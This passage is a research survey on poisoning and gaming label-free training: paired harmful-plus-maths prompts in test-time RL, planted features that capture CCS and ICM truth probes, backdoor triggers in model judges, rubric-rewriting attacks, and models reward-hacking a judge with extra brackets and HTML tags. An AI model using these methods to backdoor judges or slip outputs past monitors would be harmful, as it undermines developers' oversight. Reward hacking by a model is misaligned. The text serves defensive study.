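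When researchers trained a model on the 40 problems of a maths competition, its accuracy rose and stayed up. They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of intrinsic rewards, because test sets are usually small. "Safe" here means that the model doesn't collapse on questions no one has tampered with. A small set also helps an attacker, since a few dozen added prompts can make up a large share of it.

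### Adding prompts to the training set

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker can do in this setting in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker can add prompts to the model's training questions but can't change the model, the voting rule or anyone else's questions. The team ran TTRL on competition maths problems with five models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They added about 50 prompts, which is 60% of the number of maths problems and 37.5% of the combined set.

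They measured safety with jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the percentage of new jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful response, as judged by another model. The table shows results for one collection of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Before training | After maths alone | After maths and harmful prompts | After maths and ordinary instructions |
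|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Training on maths alone made little difference. Adding harmful prompts mostly made the models refuse more, the opposite of what an attacker seeking harmful answers would want. Khattar and colleagues tried three collections of jailbreak prompts on the five models. The attack success rate fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose from 82% to 94% in the other.

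Khattar and colleagues describe this as amplifying whatever behaviour is already dominant, which can't fully explain why the smallest model's rate of harmful responses to one collection of prompts fell from 74% to zero after training on such prompts. They suggest that the voting rule explains the difference. The rule takes the end of each response as its answer, and refusals tend to end in the same few ways while harmful responses end in many, so a minority of refusals can win the vote. When the researchers changed how the program extracted answers, refusal sometimes became even stronger, so this small piece of code can affect which behaviour the training rewards.

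The added prompts also undid much of the benefit of training. In all 15 combinations, the model's maths accuracy ended up 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training on maths alone. In eight of the nine combinations with Llama models, it was lower than before any training. Khattar and colleagues had lengthened the training to make up for the extra prompts, so a lack of maths practice doesn't explain the drop. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases across different problems. One often called a problem a classic and gave the answer as 0, much like the collapsed model that Rahman and colleagues described. Someone who only wants to damage a model can therefore do so with prompts that make it refuse.

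When Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with 50 harmless instructions from a public dataset, all five models instead became more willing to answer harmful requests, by 2 to 16 points. Maths accuracy was again lower than after training on maths alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points. The researchers think rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more compliant in general. This fits earlier findings on ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't test it. A filter for harmful content wouldn't catch these prompts, and users could cause the same damage by accident.

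### Hiding a harmful request behind a maths question

The most effective attack put a harmful request and a maths question in the same prompt and told the model to answer both. The maths question comes second, so a complete response ends with a number that many of the samples can agree on. A response that refuses both gives no number and gets no reward. The reward is for the maths, but training also reinforces the harmful answer that came before it.

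After training on such prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful responses to 45% of a separate set of jailbreak prompts, up from about 1%. Its maths accuracy fell from 6.5% before any training to 3.3%. Both Qwen models also became more harmful and less accurate.

As a simple defence, Khattar and colleagues gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number. This prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of accuracy when the smallest model was attacked with purely harmful prompts. It failed against the paired prompts on both models they tested, because responses to those prompts end in a number.

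This attack had unusually favourable conditions. Every training prompt was paired, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a few paired prompts were mixed in with ordinary questions. The harmful requests for the 8-billion-parameter model came from a collection designed to break that model, and they had already worked on it about 90% of the time. When the researchers built the pairs from a more general collection, the model's attack success rate rose for about 100 steps and then returned to normal. A Qwen model trained on pairs built from the requests designed for Llama didn't become more harmful. But in both of these weaker tests, the model's maths didn't improve.

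The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers never penalized them for drifting from the original model, and doing so might have limited the damage.

These results are hard to compare with attacks on preference labels. Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 poisoned comparisons to get a backdoor through RLHF, far more than the 50 or so prompts here, but those comparisons made up only 5% of their data. Their backdoor also stayed hidden until someone used the trigger, while the paired prompts made the model respond more harmfully to ordinary jailbreak prompts, a change that a routine safety test would catch. With test-time training, though, the developer would have to repeat that test each time the model learned from new questions.

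### A more reassuring result from image models

Test-time training is older in image recognition, where models adjust to changes such as blur or bad weather as pictures arrive. One simple method, TENT, trains the model to be more confident in its predictions on these pictures, which resembles training on an intrinsic reward. Early studies concluded that such methods were very easy to poison.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that those studies had given the attacker too much power. Some attackers could see the model's current weights and other users' pictures, and others could submit all their poisoned pictures before anyone else used the system. In the more realistic test, the attacker knew only the original model and had to submit poisoned pictures among everyone else's. The attacker could plan the attack by training a copy to imitate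 the live model's responses to the attacker's own pictures. The attacker still had considerable power, because half of the pictures were poisoned and each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range.

The table shows the model's percentage error rate on other users' pictures, which come from a standard set of small, distorted images. CoTTA is a more cautious method that averages the model's weights over time, compares altered versions of each picture, and occasionally resets some weights to their original values.

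| Attack | TENT | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Five earlier attacks | 18.6–33.8% | 16.6–18.3% |
| Two new attacks by Su and colleagues | 54.1% and 73.9% | 18.1% and 17.5% |

Without any adaptation, the model got 43.8% of the pictures wrong. The new attacks pushed TENT's error rate above that level, while CoTTA kept nearly all its benefit. CoTTA's protection is not complete, though, since the strongest attack raised its error rate from 63% to 69% on a harder dataset.

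Su and colleagues then added defences one at a time to a simple method that rewards confidence. Without them, the method's error rate under the stronger attack was 73.9%. Ignoring pictures the model was unsure about cut this to 35.9%, and also requiring consistent predictions for altered versions of each picture cut it to 20.1%. Adding a slowly changing average of the model's weights brought it to 19.8%, about the same as without an attack. The method was vulnerable largely because it learned from every new prediction and updated too fast, and developers can fix both problems without labels.

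Similar defences exist for language models. Yan and colleagues' consensus rule is much like ignoring uncertain pictures, and He and colleagues describe a method that also takes votes on a rephrased version of each question. Neither would necessarily stop the paired prompts. Checking whether predictions are stable helps against the attack on image models because that attack tries to cause wrong predictions. In a paired prompt, the harm is in the part of the response that the voting rule ignores, so the answer that counts in the vote may be stable and even correct. An attacker could probably satisfy a strict consensus rule by choosing an easier maths question.

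## Can a search for what a model believes be captured by another feature of the data?

Rewarding the most common answer strengthens whatever a model already tends to say, true or not. Unsupervised elicitation instead tries to extract the model's own judgement of what is true, so that developers can use it to check outputs that people can't check themselves. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and internal coherence maximization (ICM) both look for a pattern that true answers should follow. But other features of the data can follow the same pattern, and whoever supplies the data has some control over those features.

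### Finding a direction without labels

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, a method for finding a direction in these activations that separates true statements from false ones. They take a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", so one version must be true and the other false.

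The two versions also differ in their last word, which is a far more obvious difference. To remove it, CCS averages the activations of all the "yes" versions and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same for the "no" versions. A probe, which is a very small classifier, then turns each version's activations into a score between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the score of the "yes" version and p⁻ that of the "no" version, training minimises the average over all questions of

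[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add to 1. A probe could do this by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither score is close to 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 1 and 0 give zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. These models are old and small, but the result explains the interest in CCS, since overseers want a method that still works when a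 model's output is false.

### Finding labels that predict each other

ICM searches for labels instead of a direction. It tries to maximise U = α · P − I, where P measures how well the model can predict each label from the others and I counts contradictions. Qiu and colleagues show that P is close to the log-probability of the whole set of labels if the model has already seen so many labels that a few more hardly change its predictions. So ICM roughly looks for the set of labels that is most probable under the pretrained model.

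Wen and colleagues compared it with CCS and with training on labels, using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
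| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so ICM did much better there than human labels could have. It had a smaller advantage over the professional labels Anthropic uses for its products. In the first version of the paper, on Anthropic's website, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against one trained with them. In the revised version, which uses the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants did about equally well, as mentioned earlier. With 5,000 pairs of outputs, a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model was also more accurate when trained on human labels than on ICM's.

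Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, suggest that the benchmarks were rather easy. On the helpfulness task, examples with random labels in the prompt worked about as well as examples with correct ones. Bootstrapping, a low-compute method in which the model labels some examples and then uses them as a guide for labelling again, came close to ICM on several tasks. When they ran ICM on the helpfulness task, using settings they had confirmed with Wen and colleagues, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before it had finished 256 examples.

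They also found a possible leak in the misconceptions test. Its contradiction rule uses information about which answers to a question share the same correct label, so one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of the others. Part of ICM's 91% may come from this leak, which makes its lead over CCS on that task less impressive.

### Why truth has no special place in either formula

The CCS loss depends on only two scores, and the ICM objective depends only on how well the labels can be predicted from one another and whether they contradict. Truth does well on both measures, but so can many other features of the data.

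Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect CCS loss. For example, a probe could assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of words, and the reverse to every other question. Each pair then adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 questions into two groups, and all of them can achieve the same zero loss. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise notes that one would expect this kind of consistency from all binary variables.

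The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to compute some features, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Which solution training reaches depends largely on salience, meaning how strongly each feature stands out in the activations. Burns and colleagues had already found that truth was salient in their data. When they dropped the consistency loss and used PCA to find the direction in which the two versions of a question differed most, accuracy was still 70.1%, almost as high as with CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tend to give the same answers, so the consistency requirement seems to contribute little to CCS's results.

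The same can happen with ICM. Suppose a set contains 100 political statements. If the accurate ones are labelled "true", the model might give each label a probability of 70% when predicting it from the others. If the left-wing ones are labelled "true" instead, that probability might be 90%, because a statement's politics is often easier to recognise than its accuracy. P is then 100 · log 0.7 = −35.7 for the accurate labels and 100 · log 0.9 = −10.5 for the political ones. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the political labels would score lower only if they had over 1,250 more contradictions than the accurate ones, and they may have none. When the task is to compare two outputs, the only rule is that A and B can't each be better than the other, and any ranking satisfies this rule, even a ranking by length.

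Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues, since it demands more than simple consistency. But Farquhar and colleagues had anticipated stricter requirements. A capable model has to represent what different people believe to predict what they will write, and the beliefs of a coherent person or political group are also consistent and predict one another. In a blog post about how CCS could help align AI, Burns (2022) guessed that the models of the time might represent only "what a human would say is true". Burns hoped that a model would contain few truth-like features, so that someone could list them and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

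### Replacing the answer with an opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to film reviews and asking whether each review was positive. In the first experiment, they ended each prompt with one of two unrelated words, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS and PCA fell to chance (50%). PCA sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and many of them did the same.

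They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. Both methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. A model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract, so Alice had to repeat her opinion several times.

In a subtler test, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed only that she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics correctly. PCA mostly stayed accurate, so this distraction is less reliable.

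Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs. This hardly matters for security, because in both cases the person who writes Alice's line decides what the probe learns.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more methods and used more realistic data. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes less compute. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and they added a distracting feature that favoured one solution at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the feature was a professor's opinion about the answer, by less than 5 when it was extra punctuation, and by less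 than 2 when it was a change of tense.

Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website, with nothing added to them. Their accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. Although the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt was about whether news comments were sexually explicit, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception on the comments, but on political opinions that have no correct answer, it ended up marking all the liberal ones as correct.

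### When nearly all the examples are safe

Another problem is that almost all monitoring data is harmless. CCS subtracts an average from each set of activations, and if the examples are all alike, this can remove what the method is meant to find.

Suppose truth adds 1 to some activation and falsehood subtracts 1. In a balanced set, the "yes" versions average 0, so subtracting the average changes nothing, and the variance due to truth is 1. If 99% of the "yes" versions are true, the average is 0.98. Subtracting it leaves the true ones at 0.02 and the false ones at −1.98, and the variance falls to 0.04. If all of them are true, no variance due to truth is left. Any other feature that still varies then stands out more.

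Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where a score of 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. Their companion post, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* (2026), explains that the methods already did poorly on balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as length. Results often got worse as the imbalance grew.

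The maths problems were a partial exception. Training only on correct solutions hurt CCS and PCA, as the calculation predicts, but training only on wrong solutions did not. The researchers call this surprising, and the idea of a single direction for truth is evidently incomplete.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried to make the methods more robust, for example by training a probe with labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would carry over to harder tasks. A program can label these comparisons, so no annotator is needed. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached 0.87 on the malicious commands, the best result when 99% or 100% of the data was safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67 and, like most of the other methods, followed political leaning instead of accuracy.

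Another method combined 128 or 256 probes, either giving more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons or using agreement among the probes to decide how to combine them. Ensembles built from PCA directions were the only methods that followed accuracy more than politics on the fact-checked statements, but they didn't solve the problem with news comments. Adding the easy labelled task directly to the CCS loss also helped only sometimes.

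The distracting feature is hard to remove. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping the activations and subtracting each group's own average, to remove whatever distinguishes the groups. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain from this method when they applied it to the professor's opinions.

Correct labels help if the distracting feature is unrelated to them. Farquhar and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with labels on the same activations, and it worked well in all their experiments. But a probe trained with labels can still fail, because another feature may correlate with truth in the labelled data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth and deception on data in which truth conflicted with another feature, such as following instructions or being the likelier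 answer. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with the instructions. Someone has to know which answers are true to build such training data, although easy facts seem to be enough.

### What could someone do by editing the unlabelled data?

In these experiments, researchers planted features, or chose datasets that already had them, to see whether the methods would fail. None of the experiments involved an attacker. If the results carry over to attacks, a person who can edit the unlabelled examples could attach an expert's approval to some and an expert's disapproval to others. A detector trained on those examples might learn to recognise approval instead of safety, and the attacker could then get a harmful output past the detector by attaching approval to it.

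An attacker who supplies political statements might not have to plant anything, because they could choose genuine statements so that the accurate ones mostly lean one way. Each statement would pass inspection, and a detector that had learned to track political leaning instead of truth would look accurate on data from the same source. Flooding the set with safe examples could also weaken a detector, but this takes a lot of data. An attacker would have to add 49,000 safe examples to a set of 500 safe and 500 malicious ones to make it 99% safe.

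The biggest gap in the evidence is the poisoning rate. Farquhar and colleagues added their words and explicit opinions to every prompt, and Canavan and colleagues altered every maths problem, whereas the attacks on preference labels needed only a few percent of the data. A simplified version of PCA gives some idea of what a smaller share could do. Suppose again that truth shifts an activation by 1 in either direction, and that the attacker plants an unrelated feature in a share ε of the examples, which shifts a different activation by s in either direction, equally often. The planted feature has a variance of εs², and PCA finds it first if that exceeds the variance due to truth. In a balanced set, the condition is

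s > 1/√ε

At a poisoning rate of 100%, the planted feature only has to be stronger than truth. At 1%, it has to be ten times as strong. But if 99% of the examples are safe, the variance due to truth is only 0.04, and a feature planted in 1% of the examples has to be only about twice as strong. The ordinary imbalance of monitoring data could therefore make this attack much easier. CCS and ICM are more complicated than PCA, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

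ICM may be harder to capture than CCS. Wen and colleagues paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. ICM recovered this preference no better than chance. A planted feature apparently would capture ICM only if the model connects it with the question, as it does with a professor's opinion. Corrupting the few labels that ICM starts from also seems to achieve little, since accuracy on the misconceptions test fell only moderately when all of them were wrong.

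An attacker choosing a feature would need some idea of what is salient to the model. Experiments on a similar open model might provide this, though nobody has shown that salience carries over well enough between models. The developer could also search the data for an expert's opinion that keeps recurring and remove it, but could hardly remove political leaning from political statements.

There seems to be no published test, from 2026 or earlier, of an adversary who edits the unlabelled data for CCS or ICM. The closest work from 2026 is probably *Rapid Poison*, which studies poisoning attacks on a different kind of system, a framework for quickly teaching safety filters to block new jailbreaks. Researchers could run a direct test with fairly few resources by adding the professor's opinion to 1%, 5% and 25% of the maths problems and measuring at which share the methods start to follow it.

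## What changes when a model supplies the labels?

ICM has a model guess labels that are consistent with one another. A more common way to avoid human labels is to have a language model judge which of two answers is better. Researchers call training on these judgments reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early example, in which Anthropic used model-supplied labels to make a model less harmful. People wrote a set of principles. A language model read a conversation, two possible replies and one of the principles, and chose the less harmful reply. A reward model then learned from these choices as it would from human labels. Crowdworkers still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

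Written principles have since taken on a larger role. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026, and Claude uses it to generate training data for future models, including rankings of possible responses. In other pipelines, the judge model scores each answer during training, without using stored labels.

If 40 contractors share the labelling equally, a dishonest one controls 2.5% of the labels, while a corrupted model judge that replaces them controls all of them. An attacker can no longer bribe a labeller, but can try to poison the judge's training data, edit its instructions or write text that it misjudges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 papers and found 45 on the security of such judges. In one attack it lists, text planted in an answer makes the judge select that answer.

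### Poisoning the judge's training data

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100,000 examples to score answers from 1 to 5. Their attacker owns another model, which puts a trigger in every answer, and wants the judge to give those answers top marks. They considered three levels of access to the judge's training data:

- **Minimal:** the attacker writes some of the text but can't choose its scores or which examples enter the training set. This is the position of someone who publishes web pages. To simulate it, the researchers added the trigger to examples that already had the top score.
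- **Partial:** the attacker also chooses the scores, like a dishonest annotator.
- **Full:** the attacker also chooses which examples to poison, like someone who distributes a judge they have trained themselves.

The table shows the average score of the attacker's answers before and after the researchers poisoned 10% of the judge's data. They tried three triggers: a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure.

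| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

With minimal access, only the rare word worked, and barely 1% of the answers got top marks, compared with 94% with full access. Poisoning 1% of the data raised the score from about 1.4 to 4.6, but that test also assumed full access, and an attacker who can supply a finished judge has little reason to keep the poisoning rate low.

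The attack was weaker on comparisons, which RLAIF often uses instead of scores. Full access raised the attacker's model's win rate from 22.5% to 95%. Partial access, which is what a dishonest annotator would have, made no real difference (27.5% before, 25% after).

The attack also needs the trigger to appear in what the judge reads. A company that enters its own model in a competition can easily arrange this, but someone attacking another developer's training run can't make the model write the trigger. Putting the trigger in the question also raised scores, but it would presumably do so for every answer to that question, and many training methods learn only from differences between answers to the same question. Safety filters are more exposed because users write the text the filters check. With 10% of its data poisoned, a small Llama filter passed 83% of unsafe prompts containing the trigger,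 up from 45%.

Tong and colleagues found a simple repair called model merging. They averaged the weights of two poisoned judges built on the same base model, one trained to give scores and one to compare answers. Merging lowered the average score under full access from 4.90 to 1.62, and no answer got top marks. Under partial access, the score fell from 2.96 to 1.60. Merging did not help against the minimal attack, which needs the least access, where the score went from 2.33 to 2.38. The judges were also weak by 2026 standards. Even the unpoisoned judge gave the same score as a reference model, GPT-4o-mini, only 42.5% of the time.

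### Editing the instructions and fooling the reader

Judges usually follow a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can change the rubric but not the judge or the answers. The developer checks each new rubric on a benchmark and then uses it on other data. The attacker has small samples of both.

The attacker collects cases from data outside the benchmark that the judge got right and presents them as mistakes to a second language model, which rewrites the rubric to "correct" them. The rewrites also correct real mistakes on the benchmark. After several rounds, the attacker keeps only rubrics that do at least as well as the original on the benchmark, then picks the one that does worst on the other data. Accuracy on that data fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Models trained with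 DPO on the resulting labels picked up the same bias. Using several judges or several benchmarks reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

People who label data also follow written instructions, so this entry point isn't new. But forty people may interpret a changed instruction in different ways, and some of them might question it.

A model can also learn, without an attacker, to write answers that mislead a judge, as it can with human raters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that scored answers to school maths problems. The judge could see the correct answers, yet its scores kept climbing after accuracy had peaked, because the model being trained had learned to add extra brackets and HTML tags. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the worst of this. *Debate Training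 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when models argued against each other in front of the judge, accuracy peaked higher than in ordinary training and stayed high.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

A model can pick up another model's trait from data that show no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

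The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal or person, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list. They trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a control student on lists from a teacher without the instruction, then asked both students about their favourites.

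In the most striking case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "Donald Trump" 78% of the time after learning from a teacher model that favored him, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the numbers a panda-favoring teacher produced from ordinary ones. But the effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and the Qwen students of teachers that favored dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Learning from teachers that favored animals also reduced Qwen's share of valid answers from 99% to about 50%, which a developer might notice.

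Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, θ. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher has moved to θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any data, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference with one step of size η, its weights change by

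ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or has no effect along that direction. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition on models with 160 million parameters. It counted the students that were more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal, and measured the median rise in that probability among them.

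| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting model isn't strictly necessary, then, but without one the effect is usually tiny.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it comes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished with full fine-tuning and mostly vanished when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

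It is also unclear whether scrambling the data helps. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw, preserving only the teacher's number frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one model family and 5% to 36% in another.

### Can labels alone carry a trait?

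A judge's labels contain far less information than a teacher's text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a copy of the same model served as the judge. The researchers computed how much its probability for each list rose when they told the judge that it loved a certain animal. They labeled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

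One student model was trained with DPO on labels set by a judge model's internal probabilities, and another on the same labels reversed. The first favoured the judge's animal more than the second did on 82% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. A figure of 50% would mean no effect. When the judge instead stated its choice in text, as judges normally do, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34% respectively, so the preference didn't transfer as intended. An attacker would probably need a judge whose internal probabilities set the labels.

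Scores can have the same effect during reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented words or numbers, which a judge model that favoured one animal then scored. The student's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by several percent. They occurred partly because the judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced their students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

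Using an unrelated judge doesn't rule out every hidden influence. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which ordinary text carried biases between model families and none of the tested defences reliably detected them. An attacker might not have to write anything. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a method that transfers a bias by selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset, so every pair can be genuine.

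### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose five judges each err 10% of the time and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least three err:

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

A majority vote of five judges, each wrong in 10% of cases, is wrong in about 0.9% of cases if their errors are independent. Five copies of one judge that always err together are still wrong in 10% of cases, so the extra four do not improve accuracy.

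Real judges fall somewhere between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

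For nine judges the result is 2.2, and adding more judges of this kind can't raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the five-judge example, if all five shared a single verdict 39% of the time and judged independently otherwise, the majority would be wrong in about 4.4% of cases.

Kohli's panel of nine model judges was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten people provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people share mistakes too, but less. This comparison somewhat favours people, because answers were counted as right if they matched what most of 100 human annotators had chosen. But the judges did no better on preference comparisons with fixed answers, where the nine provided the equivalent of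 2.0 independent votes.

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so other labelers can't outvote a wrong label. Independent labelers still help, because random label errors do less damage than consistent ones, and a single model judge's errors tend to be consistent. Someone who finds a phrase that fools the judge once can probably use it on thousands of comparisons.

### Varied judges, audits and repeated tests

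Using judges from different companies does not eliminate correlated errors. A 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of varied small models beat a single large judge. But in Kohli's results, the most correlated pair of judges came from different companies, Anthropic and Google, and a panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.9 votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and judges built specifically to make decisions.

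A varied panel of judges should work better against planted corruption than against shared mistakes. A backdoor in one judge gives an attacker only one vote out of several, and Kim and Choi's results suggest that a hidden trait does not transfer easily between model families. An attacker who could poison text that several companies use for pretraining might still affect all the judges at once.

Developers can also audit a judge against a small set of human labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this because judges overrate weaker models that share their mistakes, especially models from the same company. An audit would probably catch Ding and colleagues' rubric attack if the labels came from the data the judge actually works on. With 200 labelled examples, the margin of error on accuracy is roughly 6 percentage points, so a 20-point drop would be obvious.

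Rare errors are much harder to catch. If a trigger appears in one in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling fails when the judge is wrong on a rare set of outputs. It proposes choosing more carefully which outputs people label, to limit the harm from a wrong judge. Attackers can also target the audit labels, since corrupting a few hundred of them could hide a fault that affects the whole training set.

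A model is easier to test than a person. A developer can freeze a judge and give it the same cases thousands of times, swapping the order of the answers or adding suspicious phrases. People get tired, remember earlier cases and may realise they are being tested. Kohli reran all nine judges on the same 1,000 questions with reworded instructions and with the labels in reverse order, which would be expensive with people. But attackers with access to the judge can run such tests too. Ding and colleagues found their harmful rubrics by trying one version after another, so it matters who can query the judge and how often.

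## Who can reach the labels, and who can reach the unlabelled data?

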